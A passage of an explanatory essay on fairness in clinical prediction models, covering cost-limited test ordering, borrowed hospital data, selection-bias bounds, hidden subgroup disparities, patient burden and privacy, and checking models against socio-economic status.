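The number *λ* sets how much each dollar counts against a gain in information. The software starts with free data, such as vital signs, and simulates the likely results of each test that the remaining budget allows. It orders the test with the highest score, adds the real result and scores the remaining tests again. It stops when no test scores above zero or the budget runs out.

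Bingham tested the rule on 202,971 hospital admissions with 21 possible conditions, using Medicare prices. With a limit of $30 per patient, it spent 6.6% of what all the tests would have cost. Its diagnoses were poor, averaging 0.18 on a 0-to-1 score that combines the share of cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that were correct. The software could buy any test the hospital had done during the stay, including those whose results a doctor would not have had on the first day.

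The rule ignores groups, and it can fail the patients who most need a test. A crude model gives a risk of 3.6% to the 750 people with no diabetes test on file, but the 150 of them who seldom see a doctor have a true risk of 10%. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, in bits (the standard unit of information), is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). This is 0.22 bits at a risk of 3.6% and 0.47 at 10%, and a perfect test would remove all of it. If the cost of the test counts as 0.3 bits, the software will order it for none of the 750, although it is worth ordering for the 150, because the model underestimates the uncertainty for patients whose records are empty.

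Better estimates of uncertainty would help. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) develops a method that gives each patient a set of likely outcomes, which should include the true outcome 90% of the time even in small groups. One group in its hospital benchmark is defined by public insurance, though insurance type is also an input to the model. In tests on artificial data, the sets included the true outcome close to 90% of the time at every sample size.

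A more direct solution is to test a random sample of people who have no result, whatever the model predicts for them. If a clinic tested 100 of the 150, it would find about ten cases where the model predicted three or four. The results would also supply the training data that the ordering rules need, because the usual methods assume a training set in which every patient has had every test (*AFABench*, 2025). *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) uses extra information about individuals to even out error rates between groups. It also assumes a fixed training set and leaves combining its method with recruiting to later work.

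### Borrowing records from other hospitals

Recruiting patients is slow, so a hospital may prefer to add another hospital's records. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) tested this with 12 American hospitals. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 intensive care patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group at the first hospital. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, for the most and least helpful sources.

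| Source added | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Median | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Best, after recalibration | +3.4 | +2.8 | +8.7 |
| Worst, after recalibration | −5.9 | +1.2 | −13.0 |

At one hospital, every added data source improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients but reduced it for other patients. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the decline.

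A group's share of a source's patients, the number of its patients in the source, and the similarity between the two hospitals' patients all failed to predict whether the group would benefit. The change in the group's results did track mean discrepancy, the gap between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. If 10% of a group have the outcome and the model flags 25%, at least 15% of the model's predictions for that group must be wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend the source that shrinks this gap most.

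That advice is of limited use, because calculating the gap requires training a model with each source and testing it on patients with known outcomes from the group. A developer who has done that could measure accuracy directly. Tan and colleagues also conclude that recalibrating the model after adding data improves the worst cases, but their figures support this only for white patients.

Some of the swings may be due to chance. At one of the hospitals, about 5% of patients were Black, which would be about 18 people in a test set of 400, so a single changed prediction moves the model's accuracy for them by more than five points. Averaging over several runs reduces this problem but does not remove it. The study compared ethnic groups, and the results for income groups could differ. Still, it gives a hospital good reason to test whether borrowed data helps its own poorer patients before using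 it.

### People missing from the data

A hospital can check a model only on its own patients, and people with little access to care are often not among them. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, estimate how large a model's average error could be in the whole population. They cite Epic's sepsis model. Its developers trained it on data from three health systems, and critics later found that it worked poorly elsewhere.

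Suppose people on low incomes make up 15% of a hospital's records but 30% of the region, and the model's average error is 0.30 for them and 0.20 for everyone else. The average error across the records is 0.215. Giving each low-income patient a weight of 2 and each other patient a weight of 0.82 matches the income mix of the region and raises the average error to 0.23.

Other factors, such as unemployment, may also keep people out of the records, and the region may publish only the overall unemployment rate. Liu and colleagues' method uses such averages to work out which other factors matter, then assumes their worst-case effect on the error. If a type of low-income patient is up to 1.5 times as common among the unemployed as among low-income patients in general, the method multiplies that patient's weight by 1.5. If this applies to all low-income patients and nobody else, the upper bound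 on the error is 0.3 × 0.30 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.275.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us. They left some people out according to factors such as income and insurance, then compared the bound with the true error for everyone. The bound held in 97% of prediction tasks, compared with 82% for the best ordinary weighting method. It can fail when the sample is small or the selection is severe. It also assumes that every kind of person had some chance of entering the data, so it cannot account for people who never see a doctor. When the bound is large, Liu and colleagues advise delaying the model's use and collecting more representative data or correcting the model.

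### Groups that no variable identifies

The badly served patients may not match any category in the records. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) searched for groups that a model for detecting enlarged hearts served badly, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They sorted the test images into 15 clusters according to the model's predictions and the image features that a separate, non-medical model extracted. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts such as sex, race and other illnesses.

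In the worst cluster, the model correctly identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. This is partly because the clustering used the model's predictions, and so grouped its positive predictions together. Other clusters are more informative. Many corresponded to the angle of the X-ray or to devices such as tubes and pacemakers, while race and sex played a smaller part. Some had no explanation in the available data, and a developer should ask a radiologist to examine those before deciding what to collect.

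Combining two recorded characteristics, such as race and sex, can also reveal a hidden group that a model serves badly. In an intensive care model examined in *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), a measure that combines precision with the share of deaths found was 0.61 overall, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. Part of the drop for Black patients reflects their lower death rate, 9% against 13%, because the measure falls when the outcome is rarer. The small number of Black patients does not alone explain the rest, since the model did better for Hispanic and Asian patients, who were fewer.

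### Burden and privacy

Collecting more data from poorer patients burdens people with the least time and money. An extra visit can mean an unpaid day off, and *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (2023) notes that some tests, such as biopsies, can harm the patient. Most of the benefit also goes to later patients. In the invented case, if 50,000 people from the poorer group used the model each year, cutting its error from 0.20 to 0.15 would prevent 2,500 wrong predictions a year, but the 1,200 recruits would gain little.

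A hospital can make data collection fairer to patients by paying for their travel and time, choosing tests that doctors would recommend anyway, and treating any illness it finds. A woman who learns that she has diabetes but cannot afford the drugs gains very little. Testing also uses money that could pay for treatment. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (2019) proposes a method that funds both screening and help from one budget and guarantees each group a minimum benefit.

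Cai and colleagues accept that in some settings privacy should outweigh a better model. People without legal residence or with debts to the hospital may have good reason not to want more information in their file. The alternatives are to use artificial data or a different model, or for doctors to rely less on the prediction for these patients.

### Recording socio-economic status to check a model

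A developer who leaves socio-economic status out of a model still needs data on it to find out whether the model works for poorer patients. In the earlier example of 200 people with a predicted risk of 7%, the model looks perfect for the group as a whole, but the true figure in the poor district is 10%. Chen and colleagues left ethnicity out of their model and used it only to compare errors. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a heart disease model used age, weight, vital signs and habits, and income was used only to check the model. However, according to a review that Bissoto and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of AI devices approved by the FDA report anything on socio-economic factors.

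Privacy law limits the recording of patients' income and education more than discrimination law does. Under EU rules, a hospital needs a lawful reason to collect these data, must state its purpose and may collect only what that purpose requires. US federal privacy rules let a hospital use its own records to assess the quality of its care without each patient's permission, but research normally needs permission or a waiver. Liu and colleagues note that assembling records for a whole population could conflict with privacy rules.

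A hospital can check how well a model predicts risk for poorer patients without recording every patient's income. If 400 poorer patients have a true risk of 10%, the observed rate will usually fall between 7% and 13%, which is enough to show that a model predicting 4% underestimates their risk. With 1,600 patients, the range narrows to between 8.5% and 11.5%. The hospital could therefore ask a random sample of patients two or three questions about income, education and insurance, and keep the answers out of the model and inaccessible to the billing office.

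Some people will refuse to answer, and the poorest may refuse most often. The hospital already holds patients' addresses, so it can compare the deprivation scores of the areas where refusers and responders live. This can show whether the sample has missed the patients the check is for, though the scores are too crude to replace the answers.
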